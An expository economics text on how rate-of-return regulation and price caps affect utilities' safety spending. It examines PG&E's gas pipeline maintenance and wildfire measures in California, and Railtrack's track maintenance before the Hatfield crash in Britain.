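Severe accidents are too rare to show whether selling a reactor changes its risk of one. Suppose each reactor has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a severe accident each year, and a sale triples it. If 50 sold reactors then operate for ten years, there is still an 86% chance that none of them has a severe accident.

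Hausman also warns that the result may not hold for a reactor that is about to close. The owner then has little future revenue to protect and may decide that an expensive repair isn't worth making.

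## Pipeline and wildfire safety at Pacific Gas and Electric

Federal inspectors can order safety work at American reactors and shut a plant if its owner doesn't do it. Gas pipelines and power lines get less scrutiny, so how safety work is funded through prices may matter more. Critics of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies gas and electricity to most of northern and central California, say that before a gas explosion in 2010 it didn't spend all the money it had collected for pipeline work. They also make the opposite complaint, that since wildfires bankrupted it in 2019 it has tried to spend far too much on burying power lines.

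### The San Bruno explosion

On 9 September 2010 a PG&E gas pipeline burst in a residential area of San Bruno, near San Francisco. The blast left a crater about 72 feet long and 26 feet wide, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011). The escaping gas caught fire, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes.

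PG&E failed to catch a bad weld in the pipe when it laid that section in 1956. Its inspection programme never found the defect, and the pipe burst when poorly planned electrical work at a terminal raised the pressure. The NTSB also blamed state and federal regulators, who had exempted existing pipelines from pressure tests that would probably have exposed the defect.

### Money for pipeline work

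After the explosion, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which sets PG&E's prices, hired Overland Consulting to compare what customers had paid for gas work with what the company had spent. Overland first examined the large transmission pipelines, the kind that exploded. It found that PG&E had diverted tens of millions of dollars from maintaining them, according to the Consumer Federation of California's *PG&E shorted gas-system safety, audit finds*.

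A second audit covered the smaller lines that bring gas to homes and businesses. From 1999 to 2010, PG&E regularly spent less on fixing and maintaining them than it collected for that purpose, a shortfall of $50 million, or about $4 million a year (Insurance Journal, 2013). Overland couldn't say exactly where the money went, but it blamed ineffective executive management. PG&E disputed some of the findings and said that in recent years it had spent more on improvements than customers had paid for (Claims Journal, 2013).

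PG&E could keep the difference because of regulatory lag, and because a rate case doesn't normally require a company to follow a budget. If the company asks again for money to do the work it skipped, customers may pay for the same work twice.

This makes it more tempting to skip maintenance than construction. If prices include $10 million a year for maintenance and the company does none of it, the company keeps $10 million a year. If prices instead assume $10 million of new pipe that the company never builds, it keeps only the depreciation and return that customers pay on that pipe. For pipe expected to last 20 years and earn 8%, that is about $1.3 million in the first year.

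A company may underspend because it found a cheaper way to do the work or moved the money to a more urgent job, rather than through neglect. It can also be hard to tell how much the regulator meant the company to spend, particularly after a settlement that fixes total revenue without itemising it. The consultancy Brattle studied 12 years of PG&E's spending on gas transmission and storage and, unlike Overland, concluded in its *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures* that PG&E had spent at least the authorised amounts.

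It is also uncertain whether more spending would have prevented the explosion. PG&E's opponents in the penalty case argued that it had cut maintenance budgets from 2008 to 2010 and kept money that customers had paid for safety. But the faulty weld was already more than 50 years old, and the rules didn't require the test that would probably have exposed it. A company with less reason to save on maintenance might have tested the pipe voluntarily. The audits are stronger evidence that PG&E had an incentive to underspend than that underspending caused the eight deaths.

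### The penalty and other remedies

In September 2014, two of the commission's judges found 3,798 violations in how PG&E had run its gas transmission system. Occupational Health & Safety's *PG&E Fined $1.4 Billion for San Bruno Explosion* (2014) reports that the violations lasted a total of 18,447,803 days, an average of about 13 years each. The judges imposed a $1.4 billion penalty. In April 2015, the commissioners raised it to $1.6 billion, which CPUC (2015) described as the largest penalty in its history.

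PG&E's shareholders had to pay $850 million for pipeline safety improvements, $400 million in credits on customers' gas bills, a $300 million fine to the state and about $50 million for other safety measures, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *CPUC Penalizes PG&E $1.6 Billion for Pipeline Violations*. Most of the $850 million was for capital that PG&E couldn't add to its rate base. Otherwise, the company could have profited from fixing problems it had neglected. Shareholders would have gained about $57 million if PG&E had added the whole $850 million to its rate base, assuming a return gap of one percentage point and a 20-year life.

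Shareholder-funded work has an advantage over a fine because the money pays for safer pipes. But a regulator normally orders it only after something has gone wrong, so the rest of the time only the threat of such an order deters neglect. Suppose a company can save $100 million by skipping safety work. A $1.6 billion penalty outweighs that saving only if the company thinks its chance of having to pay is above about 6%. Lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation lower that threshold, but managers may underestimate the risk.

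Before any accident happens, the regulator can use an earmarked account to set aside a sum for a particular kind of work and track what the company spends on it. The company refunds whatever it doesn't spend. If it overspends, it bears the excess itself in a one-way account but can collect it from customers in a two-way account. Here is how each would treat $100 million of approved tree trimming.

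| How customers pay for the work | Company spends $60 million | Company spends $130 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prices | Keeps $40 million | Loses $30 million |
| One-way account | Refunds $40 million | Loses $30 million |
| Two-way account | Refunds $40 million | Collects another $30 million |

The one-way account removes the profit from skipping work, but the company still loses money if it finds more trees to trim than it expected. The two-way account solves that problem but weakens cost control. California also uses memorandum accounts, in which a utility records unplanned costs and asks for the money later.

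The problem can also reverse quickly, as it did with PG&E's tree trimming. According to Borden (2023), an expert witness, PG&E spent 140% more on trees and other vegetation in 2021 than its last rate case had authorised. Borden urged the commission to scrutinise the company's growing use of these accounts. The commission has since set "soft caps" on vegetation costs, and PG&E can recover money above the cap only if it shows that the spending was reasonable.

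California also makes utilities report on their safety spending. Rules from 2014 require them to assess their main safety risks before a rate case and later explain differences between planned and actual spending. The California Assembly Utilities and Energy Committee's *Energy Affordability* (2025), a background paper for state legislators, adds that the commission tracks 26 measures of safety performance. These reports don't return money to customers, but they make it harder for a company to request money twice for the same work without anyone noticing.

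The old complaint has nevertheless resurfaced. In November 2026 the commission unanimously approved an interim rate increase of $456 million for PG&E, about $6 a month on the average bill. Focal News' *California Regulators Approve $456 Million PG&E Rate Hike Despite Consumer Concerns* (2026) reports that consumer advocates questioned the timing because the company had deferred $2 billion of spending. Court (2026), in *CPUC Proposal Would Hand PG&E $456 Million Without a Complete Record*, objected that PG&E was projecting higher profits at the same time. The $2 billion deferral is a good reason to check which work PG&E has put off, though it doesn't prove that the company is neglecting safety.

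### How much each wildfire measure achieves

Power lines start fires when they touch trees or when equipment breaks. California holds a utility liable for property damage from such fires even if it wasn't negligent. After the fires of 2017 and 2018, PG&E faced about $30 billion in such liabilities and filed for bankruptcy. It therefore had a much stronger reason to prevent fires than it ever had to test old gas pipes.

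Since then, the company has buried some lines, which is capital spending and earns a return. It has also cleared all vegetation within 12 feet of some overhead lines, though the law requires only four. This "enhanced" trimming is an operating cost. In 2021 it began using fast-trip settings, which make existing safety switches more sensitive on dangerous days, so that they cut the power almost at once when a branch hits a line. These settings need little new equipment, and most of their cost comes from sending crews to inspect a line before they restore power. On the most dangerous days, PG&E may also shut lines off in advance.

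Warner, Callaway and Fowlie (2025), in *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs*, compared these measures on the 25,000 miles of PG&E line in areas of high fire risk. They used fires from 2015 to 2019 to train a model that predicts each circuit's daily risk from weather, terrain and vegetation. They then compared heavily trimmed circuits with untrimmed ones that had almost the same predicted risk, which was possible because PG&E hadn't trimmed its riskiest lines first. PG&E switched on fast-trip settings across the whole area in 2022, so the researchers measured the effect by comparing high-risk days before and after the change.

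| Measure | Reduction in vegetation-caused ignitions on high-risk days (95% confidence interval) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-trip settings | 82% (67–90%) | $150 million a year for the whole area, plus the cost of outages |
| Enhanced tree trimming | 48% (3–73%) | $250,000 a mile, with the benefit fading over about 10 years |
| Burial | 100% (assumed) | $3 million a mile, lasting about 40 years |

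Warner and colleagues estimate that trees would have started 4.5 times as many fires in 2022 and 2023 without PG&E's efforts, and that fast-trip settings account for 80% of the improvement.

Their cost figures allow a rough comparison between fast-trip settings and burial. The settings caused about six million customer-hours of outages a year. At $10 an hour, these outages add $60 million to the $150 million PG&E spends, for a total of about $8,400 per mile of line. Burying a mile of overhead line costs $3.75 million, because it takes about 1.25 miles of cable to go around obstacles. With a return of 7.5%, customers would pay an average of about $238,000 a year for 40 years. On a line of average risk, burial therefore costs more than 20 times as much for each ignition it prevents.

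The study itself compares the measures by dollars spent per building saved, which also accounts for where fires would spread and how the risk will grow. Fast-trip settings were again far cheaper than burial or enhanced trimming, and they remained cheaper than burial when combined with advance shutoffs. Burial cost less per building saved than enhanced trimming, because trees grow back. Fast-trip settings and enhanced trimming, the cheapest and most expensive measures, are both mostly operating costs, so a regulator that simply favoured operating costs over capital would sometimes choose badly.

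Burial also becomes less cost-effective once fast-trip settings have removed most of the danger. Warner and colleagues estimate that the settings roughly quadruple the cost of burial per building saved. PG&E had proposed burying 10,000 miles of line, which would have cost customers up to $60 billion. The researchers found that fast-trip settings and shutoffs, with little or no burial, could reduce the risk as much as that plan for about $30 billion less.

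These estimates are less certain than they look, because the before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes in 2022 and 2023. The study covers only fires that start when vegetation touches local distribution lines, though these fires account for 98% of the area burned by all fires from those lines. It counts buildings but not deaths or smoke. Fast-trip settings probably still rank above burying the lines, because the difference in cost is so large.

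### PG&E's case for burying power lines

PG&E's best argument for burying power lines is that it permanently removes nearly all of their ignition risk. The company claims a 99% reduction, while fast-trip settings reduce the risk by about 82%. The remaining 18% matters because a single fire can destroy a town. The 2018 Camp Fire destroyed two thirds of the buildings lost to fires from PG&E's equipment during the study period. Customers with underground lines also keep their power on windy days.

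Another argument for burial is that it saves money elsewhere. Warner and colleagues estimate that the routine trimming PG&E avoids is worth about 11% of the cost of burial, the lines it won't have to rebuild after fires about 7%, and the reduction in ordinary outages about 2.5%. These figures don't support a PG&E spokesperson's claim, reported in Canary Media's *California's biggest utility plans to bury 10,000 miles of power lines*, that burial costs about as much per mile as strengthening overhead lines and trimming the trees around them.

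The cost has also fallen, from $4 million a mile at the start of the programme to $3.1 million in 2025. T&D World's *PG&E Completes 1,000 Miles of Underground Powerlines to Reduce Wildfire Risk* reports that the company attributes the drop to local contractors, special equipment, and shallower, narrower trenches. PG&E claims in its *Results* that the first 1,000 miles cut wildfire risk across its system by 8.4%, and it expects 1,600 miles to cut it by 18% by the end of 2026.

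Those claims depend on PG&E burying the riskiest lines. Synapse Energy Economics' *PG&E's Undergrounding Program Benefits Shareholders More Than It Reduces Wildfire Risk*, written by an expert witness for a consumer group, uses PG&E's own data to argue that the company often buried less risky ones. PG&E chose 584 of its completed miles with one risk model. By that model, 64% of those miles were in the less risky half of the high-risk area, and only 75 miles, or 13%, were in the riskiest tenth. Of the 192 miles chosen with a newer model, 35% were in the riskiest tenth. Some lower-risk work may be unavoidable, since terrain and permits limit where crews can dig, but PG&E could have chosen all 584 miles from the riskiest tenth.

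Profit is a plausible reason for PG&E's enthusiasm for burying power lines. If its allowed return exceeds its cost of capital by one percentage point, $1 billion of buried line with a 40-year life is worth about $95 million to shareholders, while spending the same amount on inspections or tree trimming adds nothing. Coal plant owners under rate-of-return regulation showed a similar preference when they chose scrubbers over cleaner coal. But PG&E also overspent heavily on tree trimming in 2021, which earned it no return. It probably spent on both burying lines and trimming partly because it feared another bankruptcy and had a good chance of recovering its costs.

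### The regulators' decisions

Two California agencies review utilities' wildfire work. The Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety judges whether a plan reduces risk, and the utility commission judges whether customers should pay for it. The safety office approved PG&E's plan to bury 2,100 miles of power lines from 2023 to 2026. PG&E then asked the commission for $5.9 billion to bury 2,000 miles.

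The commission approved burying only 1,230 miles of line. For another 778 miles, it told PG&E to use covered conductor, an overhead wire with an insulating coat. Together they were forecast to cost $4.7 billion. The California Assembly Utilities and Energy Committee estimates that covered conductor reduces risk by at least 62%, and the state's consumer advocate calculates that a utility can cover almost four miles for the cost of burying one. If the lines are equally dangerous, four covered miles prevent about two and a half times as many fires as one buried mile. PG&E would still earn a return on covered conductor, which is also capital, but on a much smaller sum.

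A 2022 law, SB 884, lets large utilities submit ten-year plans to bury power lines to the two agencies. Claims Journal's *PG&E Files 10-Year Plan to Underground 5,000 Miles of Power Lines* (2026) reported in October that PG&E had filed one. The company soon faced resistance over the cost. PG&E warned in CBS News' *Proposed SB 884 implementation would reduce undergrounding of powerlines, PG&E says* (2026) that a decision the commission was considering in November could sharply reduce how much line it buries.

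### Removing the profit from safety capital

Legislators have tried a more direct remedy. AB 1054, passed in 2019, bars the three large utilities from earning a return on equity on the first $5 billion they spend on wildfire capital. PG&E's share was about $3.2 billion. SB 254, passed in 2025, extends the ban to another $6 billion. Under *§ 8386.10* of the California Public Utilities Code (2025), that is the first $6 billion of such spending the commission approves from January 2026.

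Customers still repay the cost of the work. The utilities can finance it with bonds, which customers pay off with interest through a fixed charge on their bills. Because that charge makes the bonds very safe, the interest rate is low. Shareholders put in no money and earn no return.

The California Assembly Utilities and Energy Committee estimates that AB 1054's ban on equity returns will save customers as much as $2 billion over the life of the equipment. Supporters of SB 254 expect it to save $3 billion, according to Lake County News' *California Legislature passes SB 254*. Both estimates are plausible. If a utility normally raises half its money from shareholders at 10% and half from lenders at 6%, borrowing all of it at 6% saves about $410 million over 40 years for each $1 billion it spends. At that rate, the two laws would save about $2.1 billion and $2.5 billion.

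The committee's paper shows that $1 billion of capital spending costs customers about $3.05 billion over 40 years at a 10% return, while $1 billion of operating spending costs them $1 billion. The $3.05 billion figure is easy to misread because it adds up payments made decades apart, like the total of all payments on a mortgage. At a discount rate of 10%, those payments are worth exactly $1 billion today. Capital spending costs customers more than operating spending only to the extent that the return exceeds what they could earn on their money elsewhere.

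The laws probably do less to change what utilities build, because they remove the profit from the *first* dollars a utility spends. Suppose PG&E plans $8 billion of wildfire capital and can't earn an equity return on $3 billion of it. If it cancels $1 billion of power-line burial, it still earns no equity return on $3 billion, so the $1 billion it cancels is spending that would have been profitable. With a gap of one percentage point, this costs shareholders the same $95 million as before. The law would remove the incentive only for a utility that planned to spend less than its share of the spending that earns no equity return.

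PG&E's burial plans go well beyond the $6 billion that SB 254 covers for all three utilities. At $3.1 million a mile, burying 5,000 miles would cost $15.5 billion, about two and a half times as much. To change how utilities choose between burial and cheaper measures, legislators would have to deny the equity return on all burial spending, or pay an equal reward for cheaper ways to reduce the same risk. A complete ban on that return might lead a utility to put off wildfire work in favour of projects that still earn a profit, though California's strict liability for fires makes this less likely.

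Events so far fit this reasoning. PG&E announced its plan to bury 10,000 miles of power lines in 2021, two years after AB 1054. In 2026, after SB 254 had passed, it kept its five-year capital plan of $73 billion, though Utility Dive reports that its chief executive said this could change if legislators didn't pass further wildfire reforms. This evidence is circumstantial, because the company might have planned more without the two laws. But the largest known cut to the burial programme came from the commission, which decided to replace 778 miles of planned burial with covered conductor.

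### Surcharges for replacing old gas mains

Other states have instead made it easier to profit from capital spending on safety. Many American cities still have cast-iron and bare-steel gas mains, which crack or corrode. A surcharge lets a utility start charging for new pipe between rate cases, so it doesn't lose money while it waits for the next one.

Pennsylvania extended its infrastructure surcharge to gas companies in 2012, a year after a leaking cast-iron main exploded in Allentown and killed five people. The state normally limits the surcharge to 5% of what a company bills for distribution, and sets it to zero if the company is already earning more than its allowed return. These limits keep the surcharge close to its purpose of preventing companies from losing money on urgent work.

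Illinois allowed a similar surcharge in 2013, and the outcome there was worse. Peoples Gas was already replacing Chicago's old mains, and the estimated cost of its programme rose from less than $3 billion to about $8 billion by 2015. The surcharge law expired at the end of 2023, and the state commission paused the programme around the same time. In 2025 the commission allowed the work to resume but told the company to concentrate on the riskiest iron pipes and retire them by 2035.

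The surcharge can't fully explain the overrun, since the programme began before it and had serious management problems. But a surcharge for new pipe pays a utility to replace mains without paying it to find and repair leaks, which may make a street safe sooner. PG&E's regulators faced the same problem with buried power lines. A regulator can correct the problem more easily by ranking pipes by risk before it approves the money, as Illinois now does, than by checking the bills afterwards.

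## Railtrack's maintenance before the Hatfield crash

PG&E could keep money meant for pipeline work because its prices stayed fixed until the next rate case. A price cap fixes prices for longer, usually five years, so it gives a company even more reason to skip maintenance. Railtrack, which owned Britain's railway track, had this incentive and managed its track badly before the train crash at Hatfield, north of London, in October 2000. The usual account of the crash is that Railtrack skipped maintenance, but the company spent more than the government had forecast, and neither it nor its regulator knew enough about the condition of the network.

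### Inflation minus X

In 1982 the British government decided to sell BT, the national telephone company, and officials proposed to limit its rate of return. Alan Walters, the prime minister's economic adviser, objected that this had worked badly in the United States and suggested a levy on profits instead. Ministers asked Littlechild to compare the two plans. Littlechild (2024), in *Incentive Regulation from the Inside*, recalls disliking both. He took a different idea from a bond that BT had planned to issue, which came with a commitment to keep price rises at least two percentage points below inflation. His formula amounts to this:

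highest average price this year = highest average price last year × (1 + RPI − X)

RPI is inflation, as measured by the retail price index, and X is the efficiency factor, which was 3% for BT.

A company keeps its savings only until the next review, when the regulator looks at its spending and sets new prices. If those prices match its actual costs, a company that finds a permanent saving just after a review keeps about 29% of the saving's value, at a 7% discount rate, compared with 18% when prices stay fixed for three years. A company that finds the same saving a year before the review keeps less than 7%.

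Under a price cap, a company can gain more by delaying a repair until after the next price review than by becoming permanently more efficient. It keeps all the money it would have spent on the repair now, and if the regulator includes the work in the new prices, customers pay for it later.

In 1983 Littlechild and the economist Michael Beesley wrote that the price cap "holds the fort" until competition arrives and is inappropriate where nobody expects competition. By 1986 Littlechild was recommending it for water companies, which had no prospect of competition, because it was simpler than rate-of-return regulation and weakened cost control less. The government let water prices rise faster than inflation, by 3–7% a year for the first five years, so that the companies could pay for cleaner water. So a price cap can fund extra work, as long as the regulator knows how much work the company needs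 to do.

### Why skipped maintenance looks like efficiency

Suppose two track owners' prices each include £100 million a year for replacing worn rails, ignoring inflation. One owner finds a way to do all the work for £60 million. The other spends £60 million by doing only 60% of the work. Both keep £40 million a year until the review after year 5, when the regulator concludes that £60 million is enough and cuts the allowance.

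Rails last for decades, so trains run normally on both networks for seven years. In year 8 the neglected rails start to break. The second owner has to catch up on £280 million of skipped work at emergency prices, which are 50% higher, and go back to spending £100 million a year.

| Year | Allowed in prices each year | Efficient owner spends each year | Owner that skips work spends each year | Skipped work outstanding at the end |
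|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | £100 million | £60 million | £60 million | £200 million |
| 6–7 | £60 million | £60 million | £60 million | £280 million |
| 8 | £60 million | £60 million | £520 million | None |
| 9–10 | £60 million | £60 million | £100 million | None |

The second owner gains £200 million in the first five years, then spends £540 million more than its prices cover in years 8 to 10. At a 7% discount rate, the present values are £164 million and £310 million, so shareholders lose if they pay the whole bill. They gain if they expect to pay less than about half of it, either because customers or taxpayers will cover the rest or because the company can go bankrupt. Managers who expect to leave before year 8 may ignore the bill.

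Until year 8, the two owners have identical accounts and equally punctual trains. The regulator can tell them apart only by checking how much rail each has replaced and what condition the rest is in. A regulator that held rate cases every two or three years would have the same difficulty, but the owner could keep the money for less time. New rails would also enter the rate base, where they might earn the owner a profit.

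Neglect can stay hidden for even longer on a real railway. British Rail, the state-owned operator before privatisation, estimated that it had to replace about 800 km of track a year to keep the network in a steady condition. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, put the whole network at around 30,000 km in *Network Rail* (2004). An owner that replaced half as much track as it should for five years would fall 2,000 km behind, which is less than 7% of the network.

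### Railtrack's prices, contracts and bonuses

The government created Railtrack in April 1994 to own the track, signals, bridges and stations, and sold it on the stock market in May 1996. Other companies ran the trains and paid Railtrack access charges, which made up about 90% of its income.

The government had wanted Railtrack to earn 8% on its assets. The Independent reported that the Rail Regulator, John Swift, criticised this plan, which would have led to higher fares or subsidies. He lowered Railtrack's access charges without specifying a new return. According to Hansard (1995), the official record of Parliament, he cut them by an average of 8% in real terms for 1995–96 and by another 2% a year after that. The later cuts were in effect a price cap with an X of 2%. By 2000–01 the charges would be about 17% lower in real terms than in 1994–95, whereas water companies had been allowed large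 increases for investment.

Railtrack hired contractors to do most of its maintenance for a fixed price. The National Audit Office describes these contracts as "closed book", meaning Railtrack didn't clearly know what work it was getting for its money. Like a company under a price cap, a contractor with a fixed price keeps whatever it doesn't spend, so Railtrack and its contractors both had an incentive to skip work.

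The contractors had to recommend when to replace worn track, but Railtrack made the decision, as a minister explained in Hansard (2000). Their interests probably differed, because a contractor would save money on maintenance if Railtrack replaced an old rail, while Railtrack would save money if the contractor kept maintaining it.

Railtrack could also earn bonuses from the train companies for causing less delay than in 1995–96. It received one every year from 1996–97 to 1998–99. The 1998–99 bonus was £25 million, even though Railtrack cut passenger train delays by 2% that year and the regulator's target was 7.5%. The regulator then threatened to fine it £4 million for each percentage point by which it fell short of a 12.7% cut in 1999–2000. In March 2000 Railtrack expected to manage 10%, which implied a fine of about £11 million, but it was also likely to get another bonus for that year.

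Schaefer (2000), in *£139m paid to Railtrack in bonuses attacked as 'unjustified'*, reported that a parliamentary committee blamed the bonuses on flawed information used to set them. The bonuses also discouraged safety precautions because they rewarded punctuality. A speed restriction on a cracked rail delays every train that crosses it, so imposing one could reduce Railtrack's bonus. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, had told Railtrack not to reduce delays by cutting safety margins.

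### What the regulator didn't know

Six months before the crash, the National Audit Office explained in *Ensuring that Railtrack maintain and renew the railway network* (2000) why the regulator couldn't tell whether Railtrack was looking after its network. It found that the regulator had set the 1995 charges without agreeing what work Railtrack would do or what condition the network should be in afterwards, so there was no baseline for measuring the company's work. Railtrack complained that this made the regulator's expectations unclear and unpredictable.

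The regulator had reasonably full information only about the condition of the track. Railtrack and its contractors kept local records of other equipment, but couldn't combine many of them into a national picture. Railtrack thought the regulator should focus on results such as train delays. The National Audit Office replied that signals, bridges and stations can deteriorate considerably before trains run late. The regulator also relied on some important figures from Railtrack that no independent body had checked, whereas water companies had to pay outside experts to verify theirs.

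Even the meaning of "renewal" was unclear. The 1995 charges were supposed to pay for replacing old equipment with its modern equivalent. If a new signal did more than the old one, Railtrack could argue that it was an improvement and charge extra. American utilities have a similar reason to argue over whether a cost counts as capital.

Railtrack had also begun to replace some equipment according to its condition instead of its age. This can be more efficient, because the company no longer throws away equipment that still works. But the company has to know which equipment still works, and the regulator doubted that Railtrack's records were good enough.

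Some of the figures were worrying. The share of track in satisfactory condition or better fell from 90% in 1994 to 87% in 1996, before recovering to 89% in 1998. Most of the decline came while the government still owned Railtrack. The number of broken rails rose later. Hansard (2001) gives 752 on Railtrack's network in 1995–96, 755 in 1997–98, 952 in 1998–99 and 919 in 1999–2000. The auditors' figure for 1998–99 is 937.

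Railtrack blamed the increase in broken rails on freight traffic. Since 1995–96 freight had grown by 35% and passenger traffic by 27%, about as much as the number of broken rails. But traffic growth doesn't easily explain why that number hardly changed for two years and then jumped by 26% in a single year.

The clearest evidence of risky delay comes from the Severn Tunnel, between England and Wales. The tunnel's rails corrode, so the railway had normally replaced them about every six years. *Track condition has deteriorated in private hands* (Clement and Schaefer, 2000) reported the Health and Safety Executive's finding that this interval had grown without a proper assessment of the risks. After a series of broken rails in 1999, the safety regulator ordered Railtrack to replace the track and to slow the trains until then.

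The Rail Regulator told Railtrack in August 1999 to significantly reduce the number of broken rails. A year later, the Regulator, Tom Winsor, ordered an independent investigation because he thought the company might be breaking the terms of its licence. The consultants who carried it out published their report in November 2000, three weeks after the Hatfield crash.

### The derailment

On 17 October 2000, an express from London to Leeds derailed near Hatfield at about 115 miles per hour. Four people died and more than 70 were injured. A rail broke into more than 300 pieces under the train because of rolling contact fatigue, in which repeated pressure from wheels causes cracks that grow until the rail fails.

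People responsible for the track knew that this rail was in poor condition. The Health and Safety Commission's *Recommendations by the Hatfield Investigation Board* (2002) concluded that the railway should have replaced the rail or slowed trains down. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Hatfield report* describes evidence from the rail industry's inquiry that Railtrack knew of cracks two years before the crash. Phillips, who worked for Railtrack at the time and later led the industry's safety body, writes in *Remembering Hatfield* that the replacement was scheduled for a date months after the crash.

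The final official report, published in 2006, blamed the maintenance contractor, Balfour Beatty, for failing to manage the inspection and upkeep of the rail, and Railtrack for failing to manage the contractor. *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash*, Kemp's case study for the Royal Academy of Engineering, draws on that report to show that some of Railtrack's managers knew little about railway engineering or safety. One manager, whose job required excellent knowledge of railway engineering safety, told investigators, "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety". The courts eventually fined Balfour Beatty £7.5 million and Railtrack's successor £3.5 million, according to the trade magazine Building.

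### The collapse of Railtrack

After the crash, Railtrack inspected the rest of its network and found the same kind of cracking in many other places. It imposed speed restrictions across the country and began replacing rails in a hurry. The average share of trains running on time fell from 88% before the crash to 77% afterwards.

The safety regulator judged in January 2001 that Railtrack's response was appropriate to the risk. But the National Audit Office reports that the government and both regulators later thought Railtrack might have been too cautious, imposing restrictions too widely and for too long. Railtrack had no proper register of the condition of its track, so it was poorly placed to judge which rails were safe. Its managers also feared prosecution if another train crashed.

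Besides the repairs and the penalties for late trains, Railtrack faced a large overrun on its modernisation of the main line from London to Glasgow. The project's initial budget was £2.1 billion, and in 2004 the auditors expected it to cost about £8 billion. The government brought forward £1.5 billion of funding, but on 7 October 2001 the High Court put Railtrack into administration, a form of insolvency, because it was unable to pay its debts or likely to become so. Network Rail, a company without shareholders, took over a year later.

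Railtrack's higher spending after Hatfield may not simply have been for work it had skipped, unlike the spending in year 8 of the example. *Are Britain's railways costing too much?*, which compares the railway's productivity over four decades, finds that the increase in costs had no precedent and that a wave of old equipment reaching the end of its life can't fully explain it. An excessive focus on safety may be part of the reason. If so, poor records cost Railtrack money twice, because the company left a dangerous rail in use and then treated many safer rails as dangerous.

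### How far the price cap was to blame

At privatisation, the government forecast that Railtrack would spend £10.5 billion on maintenance and renewal between 1995 and 2001. In March 2000, before the crash, Railtrack expected to spend about £750 million more than that. This doesn't fit the usual account that the company simply kept money meant for maintenance.

This doesn't clear Railtrack. The regulator had at first worried that it was spending too little, so some of the later money may have gone on catching up. The forecast was made when nobody had a good estimate of what the network needed. And with closed-book contracts, higher spending didn't necessarily mean more work.

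Railtrack had also inherited old track. The rate of track replacement had been falling for 15 years before Hatfield, mostly under British Rail, and in most of those years it was below the 800 km a year needed to keep the network's condition steady. The backlog began before the price cap, but a private company under a cap had little reason to clear it unless its prices covered the cost of the work.

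Accident records don't show that privatisation made the railway more dangerous. Evans (2007), in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, measured how quickly accidents per train-kilometre fell under British Rail from 1967 and projected that trend forward. The table compares this projection with the number of accidents in the nine or ten years after the reforms began in 1994, as the OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010) summarises them.

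| Type of accident | Expected from British Rail's trend | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents to individuals, such as a person struck by a train | 319 | 209 |
| Fatal train collisions, derailments and overruns | 10.8 | 9 |
| Fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles | 43.5 | 28 |
| Significant train accidents, mostly not fatal | 1,146 | 915 |

There were more *deaths* in train collisions and derailments than expected, 59 instead of about 40. The 1999 crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, which killed 31 people, accounts for the difference. Evans sees no specific link between that crash and privatisation.

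The writer Christian Wolmar argued from detailed accounts of Ladbroke Grove and Hatfield that neither accident would have happened under British Rail. Evans accepts that this is plausible, but replies that British Rail might have had other accidents instead, which cannot be described because they never happened. This is a good answer to the claim that privatisation made the whole railway less safe, but a weaker one to the claim that Railtrack neglected its track, since most of the accidents in the table have little to do with broken rails.

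The most relevant row, on fatal collisions and derailments, covers so few accidents that the true effect could have been as many as eight extra accidents over the decade. The period also includes three years after Hatfield, when Railtrack and its successor were replacing rails quickly. From 1994 to 1998 the rate of these accidents was roughly on British Rail's trend, and it fell below that trend only later. The Railway Inspectorate, the safety regulator's rail branch, also grew from about 70 staff of all grades in 1994 to 186 in 2002, which may have prevented some accidents that privatisation would otherwise have caused.

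The price cap is an even less convincing explanation for the final mistake at Hatfield. Railtrack had already planned to replace the rail, and a speed restriction would have saved the passengers in the meantime. Speed restrictions add almost nothing to maintenance costs but make trains late, so the delay payments discouraged them more directly than the cap did. The Health and Safety Commission's investigators asked regulators to keep removing potential conflicts between service targets and safety, and told Railtrack to make sure its contracts contained no "perverse incentive". They didn't establish that anyone had kept trains at full speed to protect a bonus.

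Railtrack's loss of expertise probably mattered more. When the government sold British Rail's maintenance units, many engineers went with them, leaving Railtrack with too few people who could judge a contractor's work. Kemp argues that privatisation also left no single organisation responsible for how wheels and rails wear each other down. British Rail had studied rolling contact fatigue in the 1970s, and a letter of December 1999 warned that Railtrack's standards didn't guard against it well enough. But Kemp acknowledges that British Rail had never managed the problem very well either.

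Traffic growth made maintenance harder, because more trains wear out the track faster and leave fewer gaps in the timetable for repairs. The regulator hadn't foreseen the growth when he set the charges, which is a risk with any price that stays fixed for years.

The lack of an agreed baseline was the most serious weakness in the regulation itself. PG&E's regulator used rate-of-return regulation and still struggled to establish whether customers had got the pipeline work they paid for. A price cap gives a company longer to profit from such confusion, but regulators can reduce the danger by adding quality targets. In Network Rail's first full settlement, which took effect in 2004, the regulator allowed the company £22.2 billion over five years and specified how far it had to cut delays and improve the condition of its equipment.

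Broken rails have since fallen to around 150 a year, compared with a 40-year average of 750. Better monitoring surely helped, but so did Network Rail's more intensive programme of rail replacement and grinding, which Kemp reports required a 200% increase in subsidy.

### Investment by European energy companies

Evidence from other industries also suggests that a price cap doesn't have to leave a network short of investment. *Incentive Regulation and Investment* (Cambini and Rondi, 2011) studied 23 of the largest gas and electricity companies in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain from 1997 to 2007. Companies under price or revenue caps invested an average of 7.1% of their total assets each year, compared with 5.7% under rate-of-return regulation. After Cambini and Rondi controlled for sales growth, ownership and other differences, the gap was between 0.9 and 3.8 percentage points, depending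 on the statistical method.

The Averch–Johnson model, in which a cap on returns leads a firm to use extra capital, might suggest the opposite. Cambini and Rondi suggest that companies under price caps invest mainly in equipment that lowers their costs, since they can keep the savings. But only six of the 23 companies changed systems during the study, so the result depends heavily on comparisons between countries. Companies in France and Germany, which used rate-of-return regulation, may have invested less for other reasons.

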